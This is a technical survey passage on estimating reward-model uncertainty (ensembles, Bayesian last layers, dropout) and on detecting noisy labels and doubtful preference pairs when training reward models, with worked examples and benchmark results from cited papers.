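Members of an ensemble learn the same task from different random starting points, and often from different samples of the data. They tend to agree when the data are enough to determine the answer. Suppose five reward models all give the first of two responses a 0.5 probability of being preferred. On another pair, their probabilities are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. For both pairs, the average is 0.5 and the total variance of the label is 0.25. The formula in *RewardUQ* splits this total into the variance of the members' probabilities, which is epistemic, and the average of p(1 − p) over the members,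 which is aleatoric. The first pair has 0 epistemic and 0.25 aleatoric variance, and the second has 0.08 and 0.17. More data might bring the models into agreement on the second pair, while in the first pair each response is probably equally likely to be preferred.

When a full ensemble supplies rewards during policy training, every member has to stay in memory, which limits how large each one can be (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024, *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*).

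Small heads avoid the need for several full reward models. One shared model converts the prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers from its last hidden layer, and each head turns the embedding into a score. *RewardUQ* used 20 heads, each with two layers of 128 units, and added a penalty that kept each head near its own random starting point so that the heads stayed different. The heads can differ only in how they score the embedding, so if it leaves out the feature that makes a response bad, no head can detect that feature.

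Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original model and trains a small correction to its weight matrices, called an adapter, so each adapter can change the embedding itself. Adapters take little memory, but every response needs a separate pass for each one, which Zhang and colleagues consider a serious bottleneck in policy training.

Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with one network by leaving dropout on at prediction time. Repeated passes over the same input switch off different units and so give different scores. If only the last layers use dropout, the earlier layers need to run just once for each input.

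### Why reward scores must be centred

An ensemble of reward models can appear to disagree even when its members predict identical preferences. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so each member may add a different arbitrary constant to all its scores for that prompt.

For example, one reward model might score two responses 2 and 1, and another might score them 7 and 6. Both prefer the first response by one point, but the standard deviation of the scores is 3.5 for each response. A mask based on this standard deviation would discard the prompt because the models' scores differ by a constant, which has no bearing on which response is better. If each model's scores are centred on zero, both models give 0.5 and −0.5, and the disagreement disappears.

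Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, handle this by adding a small penalty to the loss on each pair:

η (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²

Here y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the other, and η is a small positive number. The penalty pulls the two scores towards opposite sides of zero and doesn't depend on the gap between them. They observe that without this penalty, the minimum or median of the members' scores would be meaningless. *RewardUQ* uses the same term and describes it as a crucial step that developers often overlook. Reward models trained on ratings of single responses don't need it, because those ratings fix the level of the scores.

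### A Bayesian last layer

The Bayesian approach keeps one reward model and measures how precisely the training data determine its last layer. The reward is θᵀz, where z is the embedding, written as a column of d numbers, and θ is a column of d learned weights. The superscript ᵀ turns a column into a row, so θᵀz multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The uncertainty is

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), with H = λI + Σ w (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

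The d × d matrix H summarises the evidence in the training set. The sum runs over all training pairs, and z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses. I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the strength of the initial assumption that the weights θ are near zero. The factor w is largest for pairs whose two responses the model scores almost equally. *RewardUQ* omits w to save computation. The inverse H⁻¹ approximates the remaining uncertainty about θ, so u is the standard deviation of the predicted reward.

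Suppose the embedding has two numbers and the training pairs differ only in the first. With λ = 1, H might have 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A response with embedding (1, 0) has an uncertainty of √(1/100) = 0.1. One with embedding (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1, because no training pair provided evidence about the second number.

The arbitrary constant can reappear here. Features that both responses share, such as the topic of the prompt, cancel in z⁺ − z⁻, so preference data can't reduce the uncertainty about their weights. Computing the uncertainty from z⁺ − z⁻ instead of z removes this shared part and leaves the uncertainty about which response is better.

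Zhang and colleagues use a closely related formula that sums over the embeddings of individual responses instead of the differences between embeddings. They prove that it bounds the error of the reward, up to a constant, if the network is infinitely wide. A developer can invert the matrix once before policy training, and each response then needs only about d² multiplications. Both versions take the embedding as given, so they assign low uncertainty to a new kind of bad response if its embedding is like those of familiar good ones.

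### Predicted variance

Like the networks at the end of the previous section, a reward model can also output a variance beside each score. The variance is meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty, such as real disagreement among labellers about a response. Preference labels reveal this uncertainty only indirectly because, as *RewardUQ* explains, noise in the rewards moves the preference probability towards 0.5. A large difference in reward with a lot of noise can therefore produce the same probability as a small difference with none. On unfamiliar inputs, the predicted variance is also an extrapolation, and the loss does not require it to be high there.

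### Confidence from a language model's own output

When a language model supplies the labels, developers can often get a confidence estimate without training anything. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared three such estimates on seven open models with 4 to 120 billion parameters. The models judged whether students' science answers met a grading criterion. Token probability was the total probability the model gave its answer, "yes" or "no". Stated confidence was the model's rating of its own certainty from 1 to 10. Agreement was the share of five sampled answers that gave the majority verdict.

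Measuring agreement among five answers took five times as much computation as each of the other two measures and ranked the verdicts barely better than chance, with average AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.58. All five answers agreed in 89.5% of cases, so those verdicts all received the same score. Agreement also misses systematic errors, which a model can repeat in all five answers.

Stated confidence had the lowest ECE on every dataset, so Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues recommend it. The evidence is less clear for choosing a mask, because among the larger models, token probability had the worst ECE on all three datasets but the best AUROC on two of them. The differences in AUROC were small, and the best average was only 0.66. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found no clear difference between models' confidence in correct and incorrect answers. The models were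 also more confident in their own answers than in answers from the user, which is a reason not to have a policy score its own outputs.

### How the reward model estimators compare

*RewardUQ* tested four methods under one procedure: 20 small heads, 8 low-rank adapters, dropout with 20 random patterns, and a Bayesian last layer. The dropout version used a policy trained directly on preferences instead of a separate reward model. It calculated the reward from how much more likely that policy was to produce a response than its reference model.

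The estimators started from either Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork models are Qwen3 models already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. Adapters and dropout needed too much compute to test above 4 billion parameters. The training sets were UltraFeedback (about 62,000 pairs), Skywork's preference data (about 77,000) and the Tulu 3 mixture (about 273,000). The final test was RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning.

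For each response, the reward plus or minus a multiple of the uncertainty gives a range. *RewardUQ* counts a prediction as confident if the ranges of the two responses don't overlap. With T right and F wrong predictions, of which CT and CF are confident, the ranking score is

RS = CT / (T + αF) − CF / (F + αT)

At α = 0, the score is the share of correct predictions that are confident minus the share of incorrect predictions that are confident. At α = 1, it also depends heavily on accuracy. *RewardUQ* uses α = 0.2 as a compromise. The first two rows below use example counts from its appendix, and the third applies the formula to a model with the same accuracy but no uncertainty estimate.

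| 100 right and 10 wrong predictions | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Score at α = 0 | Score at α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious estimator | 40 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Bolder estimator | 70 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Always confident | 100 | 10 | 0 | 0.65 |

At α = 0.2, the always-confident model gets the best score, although it doesn't help in choosing what to mask. A higher ranking score can therefore reflect better accuracy or greater confidence, and *RewardUQ* acknowledges that the score may not capture everything that matters in later use.

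The Bayesian last layer scored highest in most settings, but lower than the small heads on UltraFeedback. Model size and the starting model affected scores most. Small heads and the Bayesian layer, which depend on a fixed embedding, did much better when they started from a Skywork reward model. They did worse than adapters and dropout, which can adjust the whole network, when they started from a plain Qwen3 model. *RewardUQ* concludes that most earlier work could have benefited from a better starting model. Larger models scored higher, but with diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to their overconfidence.

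The methods differed little in calibration, with expected calibration error (ECE) typically below 0.10. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) also found that existing methods performed inconsistently across three preference datasets, although ensembles, dropout and intervals based on held-out errors generally did better than random selection. *RewardUQ* deliberately ran no reinforcement learning, so its results don't show whether a better score leads to a better policy.

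### An early negative result for ensembles

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found that an ensemble's average preference probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, but that the same ensemble did poorly at ranking. They built the ensemble by fine-tuning copies of one language model, with 417 million parameters in the main experiments, on people's preferences between summaries. Each copy had a new, randomly initialized final layer and trained on a random half of the data.

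They then used the disagreement to choose which comparisons to label. If disagreement indicates missing knowledge, labelling the pairs with the most disagreement should teach a model more than labelling random ones. With a budget of 4,096 comparisons, choosing pairs this way gave no significant improvement over choosing them at random.

That failure might have come from the selection rule or the dataset, so Gleave and Irving tested directly whether ensemble disagreement tracks error. They trained a reward model on all the human data, treated its probabilities as the truth, and drew new labels from them to train ensembles, so they could calculate the exact error of each prediction. The rank correlation between error and disagreement was about 0.25 with 3 ensemble members and at most 0.36 with 42. By their calculation, disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error.

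Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because all began as the same pretrained model. Staying close to that model lets fine-tuning work with few labels, but it also leaves the members with the same blind spots. Gleave and Irving suggested pretraining several models separately, which Eisenstein and colleagues later tried. Gleave and Irving's own experiments covered only summarisation, with models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. *RewardUQ* used much larger models, but its results don't remove the concern, because it did not measure this correlation and the members of each of its ensembles also shared one pretrained model.

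### Outputs unlike the training data

An estimator that ranks well on held-out pairs may still fail on the unfamiliar responses a policy produces during training. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested dropout on curves with a gap in the middle of the training data. Two Bayesian methods gave wider uncertainty ranges inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but the range from dropout stayed nearly constant everywhere. It widened in the right places only when they combined an ensemble of networks trained from different random starts, which takes more compute. The networks were tiny, and Djupskås and colleagues call for more experiments before rejecting the method, but constant uncertainty would give familiar and unfamiliar responses the same weight.

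Ensembles are more sensitive to unfamiliar outputs. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size. Within each set, accuracy on held-out data varied little, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet two models from different pretraining runs ranked different responses first among 16 candidates more than half the time, on both summarisation and dialogue. Eisenstein and colleagues also tracked agreement during policy training on summarisation, and it fell as training continued.

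Zhang and colleagues tested whether uncertainty grows with the reward model's error. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on labels from a larger "gold" model, ran PPO against the smaller one, and scored the policy's responses with both at regular intervals. The last-layer uncertainty estimate rose as the gap between the two rewards widened. On summarisation, the disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter models did not rise steadily with the gap, and using five models did not help. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the small models had learned the preferences less well, so the result may reflect model size more than a weakness of ensembles. Masking individual responses also depends on ordering them correctly within a batch, which is harder than detecting a trend over a whole training run.

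With language models, the ranking of confidence measures can change even within a conversation. *Not One Belief* (2026) measured confidence before and after a user tried to persuade a model to change its answer. Before the user's message, the likelihood of the answer, P(True) and a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations) all had AUROCs near 0.85, while stated confidence had only 0.56. Afterward, likelihood fell to 0.63 and stated confidence rose to 0.73. Likelihood then tracked which answer the model would keep, whether or not it was correct.

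## Can training losses separate wrong labels from hard examples?

Training already computes a loss for every example, so using the loss to look for wrong labels takes little extra computation. A network usually fits correct labels before wrong ones, so wrong labels tend to have higher losses early in training. But networks are also slow to fit correct labels on difficult or unusual examples, so a mask based on the loss can remove those too.

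### Why networks fit correct labels first

Suppose 100 photographs of cats look alike to a network at the start of training, and 20 of them are labelled "dog". If the network starts with a probability of 0.5 for each label, every photograph has a pull of 0.5 towards its own label, so the 80 correct labels have a combined pull of 40 and the 20 wrong ones 10. The output for all 100 photographs therefore moves towards "cat" until the pulls balance, at a probability of 0.8. The correct labels then have a loss of 0.22 each and the wrong ones 1.61. To fit the wrong labels too, the network has to learn details that distinguish those 20 photographs from the rest, which takes many more passes through the data.

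Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, tested ordinary training on CIFAR-10 after replacing half of the training labels with random ones. About 55% of the labels were still correct, because a random replacement is right one time in ten. Test accuracy peaked at 79.4% but fell to 57.9% by the end of training, after the network had begun to fit the wrong labels.

Networks tend to fit correct labels before wrong ones, so the small-loss rule keeps a set share of the examples, those with the lowest losses, and masks the rest. The rule depends on timing, because losses are little help in identifying wrong labels at the very start of training and become misleading once the network has memorised those labels.

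### Co-teaching

Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, applied the small-loss rule with two networks that have the same design but different random starting points. For each batch of 128 examples, training goes as follows:

1. Both networks compute a loss for every example in the batch.
2. Each network selects the examples on which its own loss is lowest.
3. Each network updates its parameters using only the examples that the other one selected.

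The share of the batch that each network selects during pass T through the data is

R(T) = 1 − τ × min(T/10, 1)

where τ is the final drop rate, which Han and colleagues set equal to the noise rate. With 50% noise, the networks train on almost everything at first, when they are unlikely to memorise wrong labels. The share then falls steadily, and from the tenth pass onwards they keep 64 examples in each batch.

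The exchange is meant to stop errors from building up. If a single network keeps a wrong label, training on that label lowers its loss and makes the network more likely to keep it next time. Two networks with different starting points make partly different mistakes, so each can filter out some of the other's.

In the original experiments on CIFAR-10, with half of the labels flipped to random wrong classes, Co-teaching reached 74.0% accuracy and ordinary training 48.9%. The small-loss rule with a single network reached 71.1%, so most of the gain came from the mask. The second network mattered more when 45% of each class's labels were flipped to one particular wrong class, where the single network reached 58.1% and Co-teaching 72.6%. With only 20% random noise, forward correction did slightly better than Co-teaching, at 84.6% against 82.3%.

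Han and colleagues assumed that the developer knows the noise rate, and their results depended heavily on the share of examples dropped. On handwritten digits with 45% of labels wrong, accuracy was 67% when the networks dropped 22.5% of the examples, 88% at 45%, 98% at 56%, and 69% at 67.5%. Dropping somewhat more than the noise rate helps because some wrong labels have low losses, but dropping far more leaves too few examples to learn from.

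### Fitting two groups of losses

DivideMix estimates from the losses themselves how many labels to distrust. After ten passes of ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the program fits a mixture of two bell curves to a network's losses on the whole training set, one for mostly correct labels and one for mostly wrong ones. The probability that an example with loss ℓ belongs to the lower group is

w = s₁N₁(ℓ) / (s₁N₁(ℓ) + s₂N₂(ℓ))

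where N₁ and N₂ are the heights of the two curves at ℓ, and s₁ and s₂ are the shares of examples in each group. Suppose the lower group holds 60% of the examples, with a mean loss of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2, while the upper group has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6. A loss of 0.7 then gives w = 0.86, and a loss of 1.0 gives w = 0.04.

When w is below 0.5, DivideMix keeps the image but replaces its label with the average prediction of two networks. When w is above 0.5, it blends the recorded label, with weight w, and the network's prediction, with weight 1 − w. It repeats the division on every pass through the data, and each network trains on the division derived from the other's losses.

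With half of the labels replaced at random, DivideMix had a final accuracy of 94.4%, compared with 57.9% for ordinary training. With 80% replaced, the figures were 92.9% and 26.1%. Even at 80%, the correct label was still the most common in each class, appearing on 28% of the images, while each wrong label appeared on only 8%. Dividing the examples accounts for only part of these gains, because DivideMix also trains on blends of pairs of images. Blending alone had a final accuracy of 77.6% with half of the labels replaced. On a million clothing photographs with natural label errors, the improvement was smaller, from 69.2% to 74.8%.

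The mixture fails if the network fits the wrong labels during the initial passes through the data. Li and colleagues saw this when they changed 40% of the labels in some classes to a similar class, such as deer to horse. The network quickly became confident in the wrong labels, so most losses fell close to zero and the two groups merged. Penalizing confident predictions during these passes spread the losses out again.

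### Weights learned from a few clean labels

Ren and colleagues weight each example by how much training on it would reduce the loss on a small set of examples with clean labels, rather than by the size of its own loss. For each batch, their method calculates how slightly increasing each example's weight would change the loss on the clean set after one training step. This change depends on the dot product of the example's gradient and the average gradient on the clean set. The example gets a positive weight if the dot product is positive and a weight of zero otherwise. A hard example with a correct label can therefore keep a large weight if the clean set contains similar examples. The extra calculations make training take about three times as long.

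On CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels flipped at random, the learned weights reached 86.9% accuracy using 1,000 clean images, compared with 68.0% for ordinary training. But random weights reached 86.1% without any clean images, so almost none of the gain on this test required finding the wrong labels. Ren and colleagues suggest that random weights make overfitting harder. Learned weights had a clearer advantage when every wrong label fell into a single class. With ten clean images per class, they reached 86.7%, compared with 69.5% for random weights. But ordinary training, stopped early and then fine-tuned on the clean images, reached 85.2%.

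### How the methods rank on medical images

*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* compared ten methods, including Co-teaching and DivideMix but not learned weights, on seven datasets. Averaged over all types of noise, Co-teaching and a 2023 method called DISC came first. That average hides a reversal between artificial and natural errors, as these test accuracies from the last five passes of training show:

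| Dataset | Label errors | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | DivideMix | Symmetric cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Artificial, 50% | 56.5% | 86.5% | 82.4% | 56.2% |
| Skin lesions | Artificial, 20% | 80.0% | 73.1% | 66.7% | 77.4% |
| Retinas (DRTiD) | Natural | 46.4% | 38.3% | 41.1% | 56.0% |
| Retinas (Kaggle DR+) | Natural | 65.6% | 62.4% | 54.0% | 65.9% |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | Natural | 37.1% | 35.3% | 21.2% | 40.5% |

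Symmetric cross-entropy changes the loss function to make wrong labels harder to memorise, without masking any examples. On all three datasets with natural errors, it did better than ordinary training, while Co-teaching and DivideMix did worse. These comparisons use final accuracy, which favours the noise-handling methods because ordinary training becomes less accurate in later passes. At its best pass, ordinary training beat all ten methods on both retinal datasets, but a developer would need clean labels to identify that pass.

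Co-teaching used the true noise rate for the artificial errors, which would seldom be known in practice. On the skin lesions, it had this advantage and still scored seven percentage points lower than ordinary training.

### When correct labels have the higher loss

Suppose now that 75 of the 100 photographs are cats labelled "cat", 20 are cats labelled "dog", and 5 are lynxes correctly labelled "lynx". Until the network can tell the animals apart, it learns to give each label a probability equal to that label's frequency. The correct "cat" labels then have a loss of 0.29, the wrong "dog" labels 1.61, and the correct "lynx" labels 3.00. Masking the 20 highest losses removes all five lynxes and only 15 of the 20 wrong labels. The network then has no lynxes to learn from, so their loss stays high and the mask keeps removing them.

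The same thing happened with the skin lesions. The dataset has seven classes, and class 5 is much larger than the others. The benchmark imitates plausible mistakes by flipping 20% of the labels to wrong classes that a trained network rated as likely for each image. Co-teaching kept almost every correctly labelled example of class 5. Early in training, it discarded every correctly labelled example of classes 3 and 6, and its accuracy on both was zero. Those examples had higher losses than most of the wrongly labelled examples elsewhere in the dataset. Exchanging selections between two networks doesn't help here, because both networks have high losses on the rare classes and so discard the same correct examples.

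A further test suggests that class imbalance is the cause. On the tissue slides, which have classes of similar size, Co-teaching beat ordinary training in every class at 20% noise. When images were removed until the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest, Co-teaching still had higher overall accuracy (87.6% against 82.5%), but it did worse than ordinary training on the rare classes.

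Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from Long-Tailed Noisy Data with Sample Selection and Balanced Loss*, found the same pattern in photographs. They removed images from CIFAR-10 until the most common class was ten times as large as the rarest, corrupted half of the labels, and trained a network for ten passes over the data. Examples wrongly labelled as the most common class tended to have lower losses than correctly labelled examples of the rarest class. Part of this gap arises before the network learns anything about the images, because a network that predicted from label frequencies alone would have a loss a little over 2 higher on the rarest label than on the most common.

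This problem hurt Co-teaching when Zhang and colleagues tested it on thinned versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using twelve combinations of noise and imbalance. It was less accurate than ordinary training in eleven of them. On CIFAR-10 with 20% noise and an imbalance ratio of 100 to 1, Co-teaching reached 38.1% accuracy, compared with 54.5% for ordinary training.

A correctly labeled example can have a high loss because it is rare, or because the image is ambiguous or the question is difficult. Ambiguous and difficult examples can't be identified from their class labels.

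### What other information can separate them?

If one loss value can't separate a wrong label from a hard example, a method needs something else to compare it with. Researchers have tried several kinds of additional information:

| Approach | What it needs besides the noisy labels and current losses |
|---|---|
| A separate threshold for each class | Enough examples in every class to set a threshold |
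| The history of each example | Records from earlier passes, including for masked examples |
| Relabelling instead of dropping | A network that is usually right about the examples it relabels |
| Weights learned from clean labels | Clean examples of every kind that matters |
| Comparison with a held-out model | Data kept out of the main training run, and a second model trained on them |
| The same comparison for each class | Held-out data and a reference model for every class or group of classes |

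Setting a separate threshold for each class addresses the problem that Zhang and colleagues found, because wrong labels did tend to have higher losses than correct ones within each recorded class. Their method fits DivideMix's two bell curves to each class separately. On CIFAR-100 with 20% noise and a ratio of 100 to 1, it reached 43.9%, compared with 20.3% when they fitted one pair of curves to all classes. At a ratio of 10 to 1, the difference was just 2.5 points. The method has less data where it matters most, since the rarest class in the 100-to-1 version starts with only five photographs. It also doesn't help distinguish an unusual example in a common class from a wrong label.

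The medical benchmark also included versions of DISC and DivideMix with thresholds that vary with class size and two changes to the loss. With all three changes, DISC's final accuracy rose from 45.2% to 57.2% on DRTiD and from 31.4% to 40.7% on the chest X-rays, slightly ahead of symmetric cross-entropy on both. DivideMix also improved, but remained below ordinary training on two of the three datasets with natural errors. The results do not show how much the thresholds contributed, because the three changes were made together.

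An example's training history might help separate wrong labels from hard examples, because a correct label on a hard example should become easier to fit as the network learns, while a wrong label stays hard until the network memorises it. DISC uses this idea to adjust a confidence threshold for each example during training. On the skin lesions, it still discarded every correctly labelled example of class 3 early on, because the network had fitted wrong labels and lost confidence in the correct ones. On the tissue slides with 50% noise, it kept some wrong labels, because the network had fitted them and its confidence in them rose above the threshold.

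### Relabelling and clean examples

Relabelling limits the harm from a wrong decision, because the image stays in the training set. In the common class of skin lesions, DISC corrected so many labels that the network trained on nearly every example with the right label, and DISC had the highest accuracy on that class. DivideMix also did far better than Co-teaching on the thinned CIFAR-10, reaching 69.8% in the setting where Co-teaching reached 38.1%.

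However, the network produces the new labels, so relabelling cannot restore a class that the network has stopped predicting. On both retinal datasets, DISC had near-zero accuracy on every class except one. Relabelling a rare example may do more harm than masking it, because relabelling trains the network to give the common label.

Clean labels avoid this circularity. Ren and colleagues trained a network to tell the digit 4 from the digit 9 when 9s outnumbered 4s by 200 to 1. With ten clean images, balanced between the two digits, the error rate rose by only about two percentage points, while standard remedies for imbalance did much worse. In another experiment, cutting the clean set to 15 images lowered accuracy by only about two points. A few clean labels can therefore help a lot, but they provide no evidence for trusting a kind of example that is absent from the clean set.

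### Comparing losses with a held-out model

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning, and Not Yet Learnt*, proposed comparing an example's current loss with its loss under a reference model, which has trained on separate, held-out data. The reducible holdout loss is

score = loss under the current model − loss under the reference model

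At each step, the program draws a large batch, computes the scores, and trains only on the examples with the highest ones. These invented losses show how the score treats four photographs:

| Photograph | Current loss | Reference loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat that the model has already learned | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| A cat in an unfamiliar pose | 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| A cat labelled "dog" | 3.0 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
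| A lynx, when the held-out data contain few lynxes | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |

The formula is meant to find the example that would most reduce the loss on the held-out data if the model trained on it. Training on each candidate to measure this would take far too long. By Bayes' rule, the same reduction equals the difference between the candidate's loss under the current model and its loss under a model also trained on the held-out data. Mindermann and colleagues replaced this second model with a small one trained only on the held-out data, so its losses need to be computed only once.

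The held-out labels can be noisy. In a test on a million clothing photographs, the reference model trained on a tenth of the same noisy data and was only 62% accurate. Selection by score still reached the target accuracy in 18 times fewer training steps than random selection, and its final accuracy was 2% higher. But each step takes more computation, because the program has to compute losses for the whole large batch.

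A noisy reference model is good enough when errors are random, because nothing in the held-out data predicts them. But if labellers make the same systematic mistake in the held-out and training data, the reference model learns it, and the wrong labels look learnable and worth training on.

The low score for the lynx is deliberate. Mindermann and colleagues argue that unusual examples are less worth learning because fewer of them appear at test time. That is reasonable if the aim is the lowest average loss, but Bankes, Bogunovic and colleagues (2023) object in *REDUCR* that it neglects under-represented classes, which have little effect on the total held-out loss. On the clothing photographs, selecting examples by reducible holdout loss instead of at random raised average accuracy from 69.6% to 71.1% but lowered worst-class accuracy from 39.2% to 27.8%. The worst-class result varied widely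 between runs, with a standard deviation of 10 points. On CIFAR-10, which is more evenly balanced, the same method raised worst-class accuracy from 75.0% to 78.8%.

Their alternative, REDUCR, trains a reference model for each class, giving that class's examples more weight. It also gives each class a priority, which rises when the current model does badly on held-out examples of that class. To score a candidate example, REDUCR measures how far the example's current loss exceeds its loss under each reference model, multiplies each excess by the priority of that model's class, and adds the results. On the clothing photographs, REDUCR raised worst-class accuracy to 53.9% and average accuracy to 72.7%.

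REDUCR needs more compute as the number of classes grows. For CIFAR-100, Bankes and colleagues used 20 groups of related classes instead of the 100 individual classes. Accuracy on the worst class was 26.0%, compared with 16.0% for reducible holdout loss. The developer always has to define the groups in advance. If the neglected examples are night photographs scattered across the "cat" and "dog" classes, prioritizing classes will not separate them from the other photographs.

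## Should doubtful preference pairs be dropped when a reward model is trained?

Unlike the photographs in the previous section, a pair of responses may have no correct label. A pair can be doubtful because the annotator was careless, because the responses are about equally good, or because people want different things from an answer. A careless label is wrong, and a label on two equally good responses is nearly random. But when people want different things, annotators can honestly give opposite labels, and dropping the labels from one side changes whose preferences the reward model learns.

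### How often annotators disagree

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement rates of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers, and 72.6% among OpenAI's labellers. If two annotators make independent errors at the same rate ρ, they agree with probability (1 − ρ)² + ρ², so these figures would imply error rates of about 25% and 16%. But similar agreement rates can arise without any errors. If half of the pairs are ties on which people choose at random, and everyone agrees on the other half, the agreement rate is 75%.

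Estimates for whole datasets also vary widely. *PORT* (2026) cites studies that put labelling errors at 20% to 40% in commonly used preference datasets. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran a program that flagged as suspicious 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39.0% in Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP. Such flags do not separate mistakes from ties or minority views, so these percentages are not error rates.

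### Preference strength

Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same HH-RLHF pairs, in a different order each time. They define a pair's preference strength as the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, averaged over the ten models. About a quarter of the pairs had a negative strength, even though the models had trained on those labels. In one pair, with a strength of −5.86, a user asked how to study for a test, and the annotator had preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of advice.

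To check the measure, they sorted held-out pairs by strength and had GPT-4 label them again. The last two columns of the table below come from the weak-signal formula given earlier, with GPT-4's labels treated as correct.

| Group of 500 pairs | Original label agrees with GPT-4 | Implied error rate ρ | Worth of one label in clean labels, (1 − 2ρ)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest strength | 95.6% | 4.4% | 0.83 |
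| Strength near zero | 54.4% | 45.6% | 0.01 |
| Lowest strength | 16.4% | 83.6% | 0.45 |

Masking the middle group loses almost no information, but masking the lowest group would discard nearly half as much information per pair as a clean label provides, because labels that are wrong 84% of the time are informative once reversed. The best weight, 1 − 2ρ, where ρ is the error rate, is negative for the lowest group. Flipping the labels has the intended effect without the instability of a negative weight.

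Training reward models on separate tenths of the data, ranked by preference strength, gave similar results. Models trained on either of the two lowest tenths did worse than chance on the validation set, and those trained on the next two were about 50% accurate. The remaining tenths all helped, although the highest was not the best because the model quickly overfitted it. Flipping the labels in the two lowest tenths made them about as useful as normal data.

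Wang and colleagues therefore flip the labels of the pairs with the most negative preference strength, soften the labels of ambiguous pairs, and add a margin that requires a larger score gap where the preference is stronger. A later version, *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), combines these steps in one rule that sets the target probability for the recorded preference to σ(strength). This probability is 0.003 at a strength of −5.86, 0.5 at zero and 0.9999 at 9.16.

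They then trained policies from Llama-2-7B against the resulting reward models, and GPT-4-turbo compared the policies' responses with those of an ordinarily trained policy on 100 prompts per category. The policy trained with the lowest tenth of pairs flipped won 66 comparisons and lost 10 on harmlessness, but won 20 and lost 20 on helpfulness. The policy trained with the combined rule won 69 and lost 7 on harmlessness, and won 24 and lost 16 on helpfulness. None of the versions compared dropped the negative pairs, so it is unclear how much of the gain masking them would have achieved.

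Disagreement among the ten models would have been a poor basis for a mask, because masking the pairs with the most disagreement would have removed some of the clearest preferences and kept the ties. The standard deviation of the score gap was lowest for pairs of moderate preference strength and rose towards both extremes. It was 0.22 for a pair of nearly identical questions about running, and 0.99 for a pair in which the chosen response refused to reveal a singer's home address.

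### Uncertainty as a reason to keep a pair

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DORM*, give uncertain examples more weight. Their reward model learns numerical ratings of responses, and each example starts with the weight

w = exp(u − γq)

Here u is the variance of the model's predictions over repeated passes with dropout, and q is the distance between the average prediction and the recorded rating, divided by the range of the predictions. The constant γ sets how heavily q counts. A high u suggests that the model has something to learn, and a high q suggests that the label is wrong.

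They compared 1,000 hard examples, where people had rated the two responses almost equally, with 1,000 examples whose ratings they had corrupted with random noise. The hard examples had an average u of 0.23 and q of 0.34, while the corrupted ones had an average u of 0.14 and q of 0.62. With γ = 1, those averages give a weight of 0.90 for the hard examples and 0.62 for the corrupted ones, so the formula separates the groups only moderately.

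This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that the reward model learned almost nothing from near-ties. The type of label may explain part of the difference. Ratings of 3.5 and 3.0 still give the model two numbers to learn, whereas a bare preference between those responses is nearly random.

DORM's second stage adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a small, high-quality validation set, and penalizes moving far from the initial weights. This stage accounts for most of the improvement. With a 12-billion-parameter model and 50,000 training examples, ordinary training scored 85.3% on RewardBench, even with the validation data added to its training set. The initial weights alone raised the score to 86.4%, the learned weights alone to 89.1%, and both together to 90.2%. In a separate test with a smaller model, DORM's lead over ordinary training grew from 2.7 to 3.6 points as the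 number of corrupted examples rose from zero to 10,000.

DORM learns one weight for each of its five source datasets to save computation, so its results are little help in deciding which individual pairs to keep. During training, the average weight of OffsetBias, a dataset built to counter common biases in AI judges, fell from 0.16 to 0.06. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of noisy or less reliable data. But correct labels on unusual cases could also get a low weight, because the weight reflects only how much the data helps reduce the validation loss.

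### Learned weights and masks in 2026

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, learn a separate weight for each preference pair. They train a reward model, calculate how a small change in each weight would have altered the model's loss on a trusted target set, adjust the weights and train again. The calculation follows each weight's effect through long stretches of training, which worked significantly better than looking only one step ahead, as Ren and colleagues did in 2018.

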